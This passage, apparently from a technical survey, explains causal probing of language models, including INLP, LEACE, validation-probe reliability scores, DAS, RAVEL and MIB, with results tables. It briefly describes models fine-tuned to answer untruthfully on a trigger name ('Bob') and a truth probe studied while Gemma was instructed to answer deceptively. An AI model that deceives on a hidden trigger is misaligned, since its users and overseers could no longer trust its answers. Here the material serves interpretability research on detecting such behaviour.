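*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) combined several of these measures and controls in a study of BERT. It tested six properties, including a word's dependency label, which is its grammatical relation to the word it depends on. The researchers trained linear probes on 100,000 tokens and used INLP to remove each property from BERT's vectors. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's output layer and measured word-prediction accuracy and KL divergence.

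In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any edit. One control deleted as many directions as INLP had, but chose them at random. The other, the *gold-label restoration test*, gave the correct value of the property back to the model. Elazar and colleagues, who call this test a selectivity control, attached 32 extra components to each edited vector, with a different learned pattern for each value, and trained a new output layer. If INLP had removed only that property, accuracy should recover.

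| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after INLP | After random deletion | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
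| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses the first four properties to predict words, but not phrase boundaries at this layer. A property's probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removing it (0.085, p = 0.87). The clearest examples are the phrase boundaries, which probes found with about 84% accuracy (always guessing the more common value would give 59%), although removing them did not harm word prediction.

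The correlation is weak evidence, because there were only six properties and ranking them by the damage from removal gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. Subtracting the damage caused by the random control changes the order. Dependency labels drop from first to fourth, because INLP lowered accuracy by only five points more than random deletion did. After this correction, the rank correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.6, but six properties are too few to establish that either. Elazar and colleagues caution against ranking properties by importance, since the removals differed so much in size.

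The errors after removal give more specific evidence. In a second experiment, BERT predicted hidden words with 57.0% accuracy before any edit. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Random deletion left accuracy on determiners slightly above its original level. After part of speech was removed, BERT sometimes predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "say" instead of "of". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. A model that has lost part-of-speech information would be expected to make such errors.

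The experiment with hidden words was uninformative for dependency labels because INLP's 820 projections removed all the information in the vectors. Accuracy was 4.67% both after INLP and after random deletion.

Elazar and colleagues also edited lower layers and let the rest of BERT run. When they removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, using unmasked input, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Later layers can therefore restore much of what an edit removes.

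### The 2025 replication

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiments for the three grammatical properties whose data were still available, and added mean projection and LEACE. The table gives word-prediction accuracy with the words visible, which was 94.12% without an edit.

| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
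| As many random projections | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| As many random projections | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| As many random projections | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

The fall in accuracy from 94.12% to 8.74% after INLP doesn't show whether BERT needs dependency labels to predict words, because random projections did even more damage. INLP's 779 projections had left hardly anything in the vectors that could affect the output, so a large fall would be expected whether or not BERT uses the labels.

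Mean projection and LEACE needed to delete only 41 directions to remove information about dependency labels. Accuracy fell by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE, much less than with INLP. Deleting 41 random directions hardly changed accuracy, so general damage can't explain these losses. Unlike the INLP result, which couldn't be interpreted, the smaller losses are evidence that these particular directions matter.

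For fine part of speech, the replication reversed an earlier result. In the original study, accuracy fell to 12.3% after INLP and 56.5% after random deletion, but in the replication INLP did less damage than random deletion. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in INLP, which needed 585 projections in the original study and 765 in the replication. The original conclusion about coarse part of speech held with all three methods.

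The size of the effect is uncertain. Mean projection lowered the model's accuracy more than LEACE did for all three properties, although both methods removed the same number of directions and left probes with similar accuracy. LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible, so some of the extra loss may come from other information that mean projection removes. LEACE may also remove other information, and the random control can't rule this out because random directions carry little information of any kind.

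The gold-label test addresses this problem. With the labels restored, accuracy was as follows:

| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 87.06% | 92.23% | 96.56% |
| Mean projection | 96.75% | 96.81% | 96.80% |
| LEACE | 96.58% | 96.83% | 96.79% |

Accuracy rose above the original 94.12% after the two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, but remained below it for two of the properties after INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the newer methods remove the target more precisely.

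That conclusion fits the other evidence, but the test is easy to pass. In the original study, adding correct labels to unedited vectors and retraining raised accuracy by three to four points, so the fair target is about 97% or 98%, not 94%. The new output layer can also learn to use whatever information survives in the edited vector. When the words were hidden, INLP removed 738 directions for dependency labels and reduced accuracy from 56.98% to 16.96%, yet restoring the labels raised it to 61.95%. Accuracy can therefore return to its original level even when the edit has removed considerable other information.

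In the replication, the researchers report a single run for each condition, on one model, and write that the runs they repeated gave similar results. The gap between 79% or 87% and 94% for dependency labels is also too large for small random variation to matter much, but the exact effect sizes are less certain.

### An intervention that failed its own check

If an edit doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may not use the information the edit targets, or the method may not work. A *positive control* helps to tell these apart by applying the method where it should have an effect.

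*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested probes on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Qwen3.5-4B was given puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one, a probe predicted which candidate it was about to mention with 96.6% accuracy. A probe for the final answer reached only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. A successful answer probe may therefore be detecting the word the model is about to write instead of a decision it has already made.

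To test whether the decoded information affects what the model writes, Han and colleagues edited the layer 20 representation along the probe's gradient, towards a different candidate. The edit was 40% as long as the representation. They had decided in advance to check that the same kind of edit could change the model's final answer when made at the point where the model writes it, but it changed none of 400 answers.

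A run without an edit reproduced the original next mention 99.75% of the time, and edits before wrong candidates changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the software was working. But the method failed a check where it should have worked, so Han and colleagues called the result "uninterpretable" and drew no causal conclusion. Without the check, they might have read the small effects elsewhere as evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

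A later exploratory intervention used no probe. It replaced the whole representation before one mention with the representation from before a mention of another candidate in the same text.

| Replacement | Next mention became the other candidate |
|---|---|
| Representation from before the other candidate | 70.0% |
| Representation from a random position | 8.6% |
| Representation from before another mention of the same candidate | 0.6% |
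| Original plus noise of matching size | 0.3% |

The controls show that the effect depends on which candidate the inserted representation precedes, not on the size of the change. Han and colleagues note that this is almost to be expected, since the representation just before a word must contain what later layers need to produce it. The final answer changed in 0.5% of the texts after a swap, compared with 0.3% without one. The researchers had not specified beforehand how small a difference would count as no effect, so they do not conclude that the final answer is independent of the swapped representation.

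## Did the edit change the target property and nothing else?

Random edits help rule out general damage, but they don't show what an edit did to the representation. If BERT still gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock" after an edit that should have made the subject plural, the edited vector may still encode "singular". If "lock" becomes more probable, the cause may be some other property that the edit changed by accident.

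*Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposed checking the edited vector itself. Canby and colleagues published an extended version in December 2025 as *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* The check uses *validation probes*, which are trained separately and play no part in making the edit. For the sentence about the boy with the keys, one validation probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, and another does the same for the noun just before [MASK]. After a perfect switch, the subject probe predicts "plural" with certainty, and the noun probe's output is unchanged.

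### Why the check needs a separate probe

The probe that guided the edit is a poor check, because the edit was designed to change that probe's prediction. In an earlier example, a probe with weights (2, 5) classified the edited vector (0.72, −0.69) as plural, although the first component, the only one that encoded number, was still clearly singular.

A second probe, trained separately, might have the weights (2, −3), because the second component was always 0 in real text and the data don't determine its weight. The two probes agree on every real vector, but the second gives the edited vector a score of 2 × 0.72 + 3 × 0.69 = 3.5, a 97% probability of "singular", which shows that the edit failed.

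The check works here because the two probes have different flaws. If both had learned the same wrong cue from their data, such as the number of the neighbouring noun, the same edit could cause errors in both. Canby and colleagues therefore train the validation probes on 40% of the sentences, train the probes used for the edits on another 40%, and test the result on the remaining 20%.

They also choose the most accurate validation probes they can find, neural networks with one to three hidden layers, because Pimentel and colleagues argue that stronger probes better estimate the information in a representation. The usual objection to strong probes, that they may learn the task by themselves, matters less here because the same probe is applied to the vector before and after the edit.

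### Why the two properties must be independent

A validation probe can indicate that an edit changed a non-target property when it did not. Suppose again that a representation (z, m) encodes the number of the subject and that of the neighbouring noun, with 1 for singular and −1 for plural. If the two usually agree in the training data, the probe for the neighbouring noun may learn the score m + 0.5z. For "the boy with the key", the vector is (1, 1), the score is 1.5, and the probe gives "singular" a probability of 82%. A perfect edit changes only z and produces (−1, 1). The score falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, although m, the encoded number of "key", has not changed.

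Conversely, if the probe for the subject partly reads the noun, it would wrongly show some change in the subject after an edit that changed only the noun.

The sentences that Canby and colleagues used come from Wikipedia, and the two properties are correlated in them. The test set had these approximate counts:

| Subject | No such noun before the verb | Singular noun | Plural noun |
|---|---|---|---|
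| Singular | 176,000 | 31,000 | 5,000 |
| Plural | 78,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Where there is a neighbouring noun, it is singular for 86% of singular subjects and 71% of plural ones. Keeping only 12,500 of the 31,000 sentences in which the subject and the noun are both singular would make the share 71% for both kinds of subject. Canby and colleagues similarly trained the validation probes on the largest subset of the training data in which the two properties were uncorrelated and the target property's values kept their original proportions.

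Balanced data make the mistakes less likely but can't rule them out. Kumar and colleagues' probes gave some weight to other features even in a setting built to be as favourable as possible to learning only the target property. The balancing also covers only these two properties, so a third that correlates with the subject's number could still mislead the validation probe.

### The three scores

The scores compare probability distributions by their *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

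δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no values.

*Completeness* measures how close the validation probe's output for the target property, P̂, is to the intended output. For a counterfactual intervention, the intended output gives the new value z′ a probability of 1, and

C = 1 − δ(P̂, intended output)

This is the probability the probe assigns to z′. If the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "plural" after a switch to plural, then δ = ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 and C = 0.9. When a property has more than two values, Canby and colleagues average over all the values they could switch it to.

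For a removal intervention, the intended output is the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the k possible values the same probability. The largest possible distance from U is (k − 1)/k, so the formula rescales it:

C = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] δ(P̂, U)

An output of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.4 away from an even split, so its completeness as a removal is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, even though the same output counts as a good switch.

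*Selectivity* measures how little the probe's output for a non-target property moved, from P before the edit to P̂ after it:

S = 1 − δ(P̂, P) / m, where m = 1 − min P

The divisor m is the largest possible shift from P, which occurs when all the probability moves to the least likely value. Suppose the edit changes the probe's probabilities for the neighbouring noun from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5. The distance is 0.2, m is 0.7, and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7 = 0.71. With several non-target properties, S is the average of their scores.

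*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

With C = 0.9 and S = 0.71, this gives R = 0.80. The ordinary mean would be almost the same here, but it would score an edit that does nothing far too highly. Such an edit has a selectivity of 1 and, if the probe gave the original value a probability of 1, a completeness of 0, so the ordinary mean would be 0.5, while the harmonic mean is 0.

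### Results for BERT's last layer

The 2024 version of the study edited the [MASK] vector in the last layer of BERT, just before the part that predicts the word. After an edit in a lower layer, attention could have brought the original information back from other tokens. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the only non-target property was the grammatical number of the neighbouring noun.

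The study covered two removal methods, INLP and R-LACE, and four ways of switching the value. AlterRep reflects vectors using INLP's linear probes, while FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow a neural network probe within a size limit ε. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including some that don't need the gradient. The table gives each method's scores at the strength where its reliability was highest:

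| Method | Strength | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.112 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | ε = 0.112 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | ε = 0.112 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 8 directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | 33 directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 comes from the February 2025 version, and all the other figures here come from the 2024 version. The 2024 version gave the selectivity as 0.78, which doesn't fit a completeness of 1.00 and a reliability of 0.83, whereas 0.72 does. The later version also adds standard errors, none above 0.002. The best strength was picked by the same score that the table reports, but the differences are so large and the test set so big that this can hardly have affected the ranking.

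For every method, stronger edits (a higher α, a higher ε or more deleted directions) generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. The gradient-based edits could reach full completeness at high values of ε, but none of the 29 values tried gave a reliability above 0.55.

The gradient-based edits have very low selectivity, averaging 0.4 or less. An edit that left the noun probe undecided in every sentence would score at least 0.5, because going from certainty to an even split is half of the largest possible shift. The gradient-based edits must therefore often have shifted the probe further, for example by making it classify a singular noun as plural.

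INLP's completeness score of 0.33 means that the validation probe still assigned one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average after the edit, which should have lowered it to 50%.

The probe for the neighbouring noun is a weakness of the experiment. It was right 88.4% of the time, but always guessing "singular" would have been right 81.5% of the time. The probe for the subject reached 99.4%, against 69.8% for guessing. BERT may encode little about the neighbouring noun in the last layer, where that noun has no bearing on the verb. Whatever the reason, all the selectivity scores depend on a probe that detects its property only moderately well.

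### From one layer of BERT to five models

The 2024 version drew two conclusions from these results. It suggested that linear methods might be preferable for causal probing, since AlterRep was both linear and clearly the best. It also concluded that removal was always far less complete than switching. The later versions changed the picture:

| Version | Tested | Most reliable methods |
|---|---|---|
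| 2024 | BERT, last layer | AlterRep |
| February 2025 | BERT, all 12 layers | Gradient-based edits in layers 1 to 9, AlterRep in layers 10 to 12 |
| Published version, December 2025 | BERT, GPT-2 and three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters | Gradient-based edits, except in layers 10 to 12 of BERT |

The abstract of the published version says that nonlinear edits are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones. The results for BERT are the same as in the earlier version, although this wording sounds like a reversal. The exceptions made up a quarter of the layers when the study covered only BERT, but they are a small share of the results now that it covers four other models as well.

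The 2024 version suggests that the exception may arise because representations in the last layer are more linear than earlier ones. If so, a linear edit loses nothing there and has less freedom to pick up accidental features of the training data. But GPT-2 and Pythia also end in a linear output layer, and the gradient-based edits were more reliable there too, so this can't be the full explanation.

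The general ranking of switching above removal did not hold up either. On all three Pythia models, INLP was more reliable than AlterRep.

It is also unclear how much of the nonlinear edits' advantage is due to nonlinearity. They were all gradient-based, limited in size and aimed at switching a value, and none of the linear edits had a size limit. Testing a gradient-based edit with a linear probe would have helped to separate these factors. Canby and colleagues also did not test the mean shift, mean projection or LEACE. The last two are serious omissions because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that both methods remove information in a more targeted way than INLP.

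Another group has since applied the same scores to the same collection of sentences. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* includes these results for edits at the last layer of two models:

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
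| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The gradient-based edits were more reliable on the small Pythia model, as in the published study, but AlterRep was much more reliable on the much larger Llama model. An appendix lists PGD's reliability on Pythia as only 0.47, but all three of PGD's scores are identical to those for Llama, so this is probably a copying error.

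The Llama result is only weak evidence against a general rule that nonlinear edits are better, because the researchers tried just three values of ε (0.5, 1 and 10), compared with 29 in the original study. The gradient-based edits may have been far from their best. For now, the choice between linear and nonlinear edits seems to depend on the model and the layer, so anyone planning an experiment would do better to measure the scores than to rely on a ranking.

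### Does a better score go with a larger effect on the output?

The February 2025 version also compared the scores with *task accuracy*, the share of sentences in which BERT prefers the correct verb form. Stronger edits generally changed this accuracy more. According to the published abstract, more complete and more reliable methods affect a model's behaviour more.

Completeness and behaviour change together, which is some evidence that the validation probes read something the model uses. We would have little reason to expect this if the probes were reading an irrelevant copy of the subject's number. But two other things could produce the same pattern.

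A change in behaviour may come from damage to the representation. A stronger edit moves the validation probe's prediction further towards the new value, but it also disturbs the rest of the vector more. Both effects could occur even if the model did not use the direction that the probe reads.

Switching and removal should also have different effects. If BERT relied entirely on the encoding of the subject's number, a perfect switch would make it choose the wrong verb form nearly every time, so accuracy would approach 0%. A perfect removal would reduce accuracy to chance, around 50%. A switch can therefore lower accuracy by up to twice as much as an equally complete removal. A more informative test would compare edits of the same type and completeness, and check whether the more selective ones leave more of the model's other predictions intact.

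### Is an even split the right target for removal?

In the 2024 version, Canby and colleagues attributed the low completeness of removal to the lack of real sentences whose subject has no number. The validation probes are trained on vectors from real sentences, so their training data include vectors like those with switched number but none without number. They dropped this argument from the published version, and it is hard to reconcile with INLP's lead over AlterRep on the Pythia models.

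A simpler explanation is that a probe gives an even split only when its score is very close to 0. Suppose one component of the representation, s, is 1 for singular and −1 for plural, and 70% of subjects are singular. LEACE sets s to its overall average, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, in every sentence, so s no longer carries any information about whether the subject was singular or plural. But a validation probe with the score 10s gives "singular" a probability of σ(4), or 98%, for every edited vector, so completeness is only 0.04.

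The validation probe in the BERT experiment may be this steep. AlterRep adds a push towards one side to INLP's projection. Its best value of α was only 0.1, but its completeness was 1.00, against 0.33 for INLP. If such a small push makes the validation probe certain, a small error in a removal will also make it fairly certain.

Canby and colleagues defend the even split in an appendix to a later version. They argue that the right target is the proportion of each value in the data when the aim is to hide a property such as gender from new classifiers, because a classifier trained on edited vectors can always learn those proportions. In causal probing, however, the model is frozen and was never trained on edited vectors. If its later layers respond to s = 0.4 as they would to a singular subject, the vector still encodes a grammatical number for that model.

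That is a fair defence of the formula, but it means completeness does not measure whether the original information is gone. In the LEACE example, retraining a probe on the edited vectors would show that the information is gone, while the validation probe would still classify the vectors as singular. A researcher needs both results to interpret a change in the output. A model that now treats every subject as singular would still choose the right verb in 70% of sentences, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses grammatical number.

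Canby and colleagues also tested whether the scores were low because the validation probes were neural networks, which can detect nonlinear traces that INLP and R-LACE leave behind. With linear validation probes, both methods scored slightly higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, and the ranking of all the methods stayed much the same. Leftover nonlinear information is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores.

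### What a high score can hide

A single score can favour the wrong edit. On Pythia-70M, FGSM had a higher reliability than AlterRep (0.61 against 0.49), but its completeness was only 0.44. After its edits, the validation probe still gave the original value more than half of the probability on average. If the output doesn't change after an edit like that, we can't conclude anything about whether the model uses the property, so completeness matters most for interpreting a null result. If the output does change, selectivity matters more, because the edit may have caused the change by altering something other than the property.

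The formulas can also give high scores to edits that destroy everything. Suppose an edit replaces every [MASK] vector with the same vector, chosen so that both validation probes are undecided. Judged as a removal, this edit has a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of at least 0.5. Its reliability is therefore at least 0.67, higher than that of any method in the BERT experiment except AlterRep. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the scores of such an edit for comparison.

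Selectivity covers only the properties that someone has trained a probe for. In the BERT experiment, that was whether one noun was singular or plural, and about 83% of the sentences didn't contain such a noun. An edit that made the subject plural and also turned "locks" into "open" could get a perfect score on every measure, because no validation probe checked which verb the vector favoured.

A perfect selectivity score can mean little. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* used the Wikipedia sentences and also CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because". The non-target property was the type of the last preposition in the prompt. In the gender test, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1.00 on both models. But if prompts like these contain no preposition, the validation probe can only learn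 to predict "none", and it will do so whatever an edit does to the vector.

Checking more non-target properties helps only if researchers report the result for each one separately. If an edit leaves nine of these properties alone and completely reverses a tenth, its average selectivity is 0.9, even if reversing the tenth is what changed the model's answer.

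## Do probes find the directions that the model uses?

A probe is trained on labels such as "singular" and "plural", not on the model's output, so its direction may differ from the one that later layers respond to. Validation probes are trained on the same kind of labels, so they can't rule this out. Researchers have therefore compared probe directions with directions trained to change the output. Most of these comparisons use an edit that copies information from one input to another.

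### Copying along a direction

An *interchange intervention* runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies part of the source's representation into the base's run. The base might be "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" and the source the same sentence with "boys". If a researcher copies the whole [MASK] vector in BERT's last layer, BERT will predict the verb as if the subject were "boys". But the copied vector also contains everything else BERT encodes there, so researchers learn little about grammatical number from the result.

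A narrower edit copies only the value along one direction. Let b be the base's representation, c the source's, and a a direction of length 1:

b′ = b + [(a·c) − (a·b)] a

The edited vector matches the source along a and the base in every direction perpendicular to a. The source determines how far the vector moves, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the strength of the edit. Both parts of the edited vector come from real inputs, although they may never occur together in a single input.

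*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the direction by training. It starts with a random one, makes the edit on many pairs of inputs, and adjusts a to minimise

−log p(source's answer | base input, edited representation)

The model itself stays frozen. DAS can also train several directions at right angles to each other, which together form a subspace.

Training on the output doesn't necessarily find the direction that encodes the property. In the earlier example x = (s + n, n), let n = 3 in both inputs, with s = −1 in the base (2, 3) and s = 1 in the source (4, 3). Suppose the model's answer depends only on x₁ − x₂, which equals s in real inputs.

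| Direction | Edited base | x₁ − x₂ | n, read from x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding direction, (1, 0) | (4, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Reading direction, (0.71, −0.71) | (3, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Direction with the largest effect, (0.92, −0.38) | (3.71, 2.29) | 1.41 | 2.29 |

DAS would select the last direction, because a more confident answer always lowers its loss. That edit pushes the output further than the real source does, and it also changes n. A larger effect on the output therefore doesn't prove that a direction is more accurate.

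### Probes and DAS on grammar

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared several ways of finding a direction, using 29 grammatical tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base was "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source was "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They found each direction with 400 examples and tested it on 100 others. The score is how far the logit difference shifts from the base's word towards the source's word. They took the score at the best token position in each layer and averaged these scores over the layers.

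They suspected that DAS could be trained to produce almost any output. As a control, they replaced the two correct words with unrelated ones, such as "dog" for singular subjects and "give" for plural ones. As with ordinary probes, the control-task gap is the real score minus the control score.

| Direction | Pythia-70M: shift | Control-task gap | Pythia-6.9B: shift | Control-task gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
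| DAS | 7.60 | 2.87 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 2.70 | 2.86 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class means | 2.12 | 2.15 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A shift of 3.42 multiplies the odds of the source's word by about 31. The probe was not trained on the model's output, so this shift is good evidence that its direction overlaps with something the model responds to. DAS had almost three times the effect, but most of that effect also appeared with the arbitrary words. The probe had a larger control-task gap than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. The probe's gap is larger than its original shift because its direction sometimes shifted the odds of the arbitrary words the wrong way.

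Subtracting the control score may penalise DAS too much. DAS trains a new direction for the arbitrary words, so the model could still use the direction that DAS found for the real words. The control shows that a large DAS effect is weak evidence that the model uses a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction is wrong. The two methods also mostly identified the same tokens as carrying the effect in each layer.

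The Fisher discriminant did little better than a random direction, although it is designed to separate classes. A likely reason is that it favours directions along which representations vary little. Copying moves the base representation only as far as the two inputs' representations differ along the chosen direction, so the edit may be tiny.

### Class means or logistic regression?

Class means ranked above logistic regression in an earlier experiment. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of yes/no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

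The two methods worked about equally well as probes. The researchers trained them on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's own answers were untruthful. Logistic regression recovered 68% of the performance gap between untruthful and truthful answers, and class means recovered 69%.

The researchers then reflected the representations along each probe's direction, across the plane through the representations' mean instead of across the probe's boundary. Reflections along the difference between class means changed the models' answers much more than reflections along the logistic-regression or Fisher direction. Mallen and colleagues show this in a graph without giving numbers. They cite a proof that the difference between class means has a positive dot product with every linear probe direction that separates the classes. Shifting representations along this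 difference therefore moves every such probe's output in the right direction, which shifting along a single probe's weights can't guarantee.

The conflict with the grammar results may arise because the edits differ. An interchange between two nearly identical sentences changes little besides the property, whereas a reflection reverses the representation's whole component along the direction. In the example x = (s + n, n), with an overall mean of zero, the inputs (4, 3) and (−2, −3) both have s = 1. Reflecting them along the encoding direction gives (−4, 3) and (2, −3), which changes the model's readout, x₁ − x₂, from 1 to −7 and from 1 to 5. Reflecting along the reading direction gives the correct readout, −1, for both inputs.

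Class means can therefore have larger effects partly because the edit is larger and more disruptive. Mallen and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the edited models' outputs still matched Bob's labels. A value near 0 would mean that the edit had reversed the answers, but a value near 0.5 could mean that it had only made them random. Edits to the early layers produced random answers with every method, which the researchers attribute to off-distribution representations.

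### Separating attributes of one entity

Grammar tasks with two possible answers don't show what else an edit changes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with entities that have several attributes, such as a city's continent, country and language. Suppose an edit copies the representation of the continent from the source "Tokyo is a large city" into the base "Paris is in the continent of". Llama2-7B should then answer "Asia". With the same edit, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

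The *cause score* is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the source's value. The *isolation score* is the share in which the other attributes keep their original values. The final score is the average of the two.

One of the methods tested was a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of many possible features, most of which are zero on any given input:

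f = max(0, W₁(h − b₂) + b₁), h ≈ W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is a direction, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. Training minimises the error in reconstructing h plus a penalty on the feature strengths. Here the SAE turned 4,096 components into 16,384 features. The SAE learns without labels, so the researchers needed a classifier to pick the features for each attribute. They also tested a linear probe trained with the R-LACE game, and a mask that selects which ordinary components to copy. Like DAS, the mask learns from the model's output.

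| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole representation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| R-LACE probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask over components | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would fail to change the target but would leave the other attributes intact. The results for the probe and the SAE are therefore poor. Even DAS scored only a few points higher than no edit, and copying its subspace for the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS adds a second loss term that rewards keeping the other attributes unchanged.

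Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, were hard to separate with all five supervised methods. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from how the model stores these facts. However, Huang and colleagues looked only at the last token of each entity's name, and other tokens might allow better separation.

### Newer benchmarks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests hypotheses about the steps a model goes through. One is that models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. For example, the base input could be "17+25=", where the units add up to 12, and the source input "30+47=", where there is nothing to carry. If models do carry a one, copying the carry from the source should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Neither input has 32 as its answer, so an edit that copied the source's answer would fail the test.

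Another hypothesis is that, on multiple-choice questions from a school science test, the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. If the source uses different letters from the base and has its right option in a different position, copying the position from the source to the base should produce the base's letter at the source's position, whereas copying the answer should produce the source's letter.

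The score is the share of edits after which the model gives the predicted answer. The table shows the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The masks select which components, principal components (the main directions of variation) or SAE features to copy.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
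| DAS | 76% (88%) | 74% (84%) | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| Mask over components | 63% (80%) | 69% (82%) | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Mask over principal components | 64% (81%) | 72% (83%) | 32% (44%) | 37% (56%) |
| Mask over SAE features | 54% (70%) | 55% (67%) | 32% (44%) | 38% (55%) |

DAS was the best method overall, and SAE features were no better than ordinary components. Mueller and colleagues did not include a linear probe, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much worse probes perform. All four methods in the table use the model's output, either to train directions or to select what to copy.

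Later entries have improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial gains from nonlinear projections with few dimensions, though only one team entered this part of the competition. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that learns the local geometry of representations without labels. The method beat the other unsupervised methods on two of the benchmark's tasks and was often competitive with supervised ones.

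*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measures how well methods can detect a concept in Gemma-2's representations and steer the model's text towards it. Class means were among the best methods for detection, while prompting steered the model better than any edit to its representations. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. Steering can show that a direction influences the output, but this is easier than showing that the model normally uses that direction.

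### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction may combine information that the model uses with information that it does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to decompose the direction of a probe that separates true statements from false ones in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was judging whether statements were true or false, under an instruction to answer deceptively.

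With dᵢ for the direction of feature i and w for the probe's direction, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features by |w·dᵢ|, the weight that the probe gives them, and then by how much a small change in fᵢ changes the logit difference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although this is much more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

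They then removed 16 features at a time by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing those that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The random control is a weak baseline because most SAE features are zero on any given input, so removing them changes nothing.

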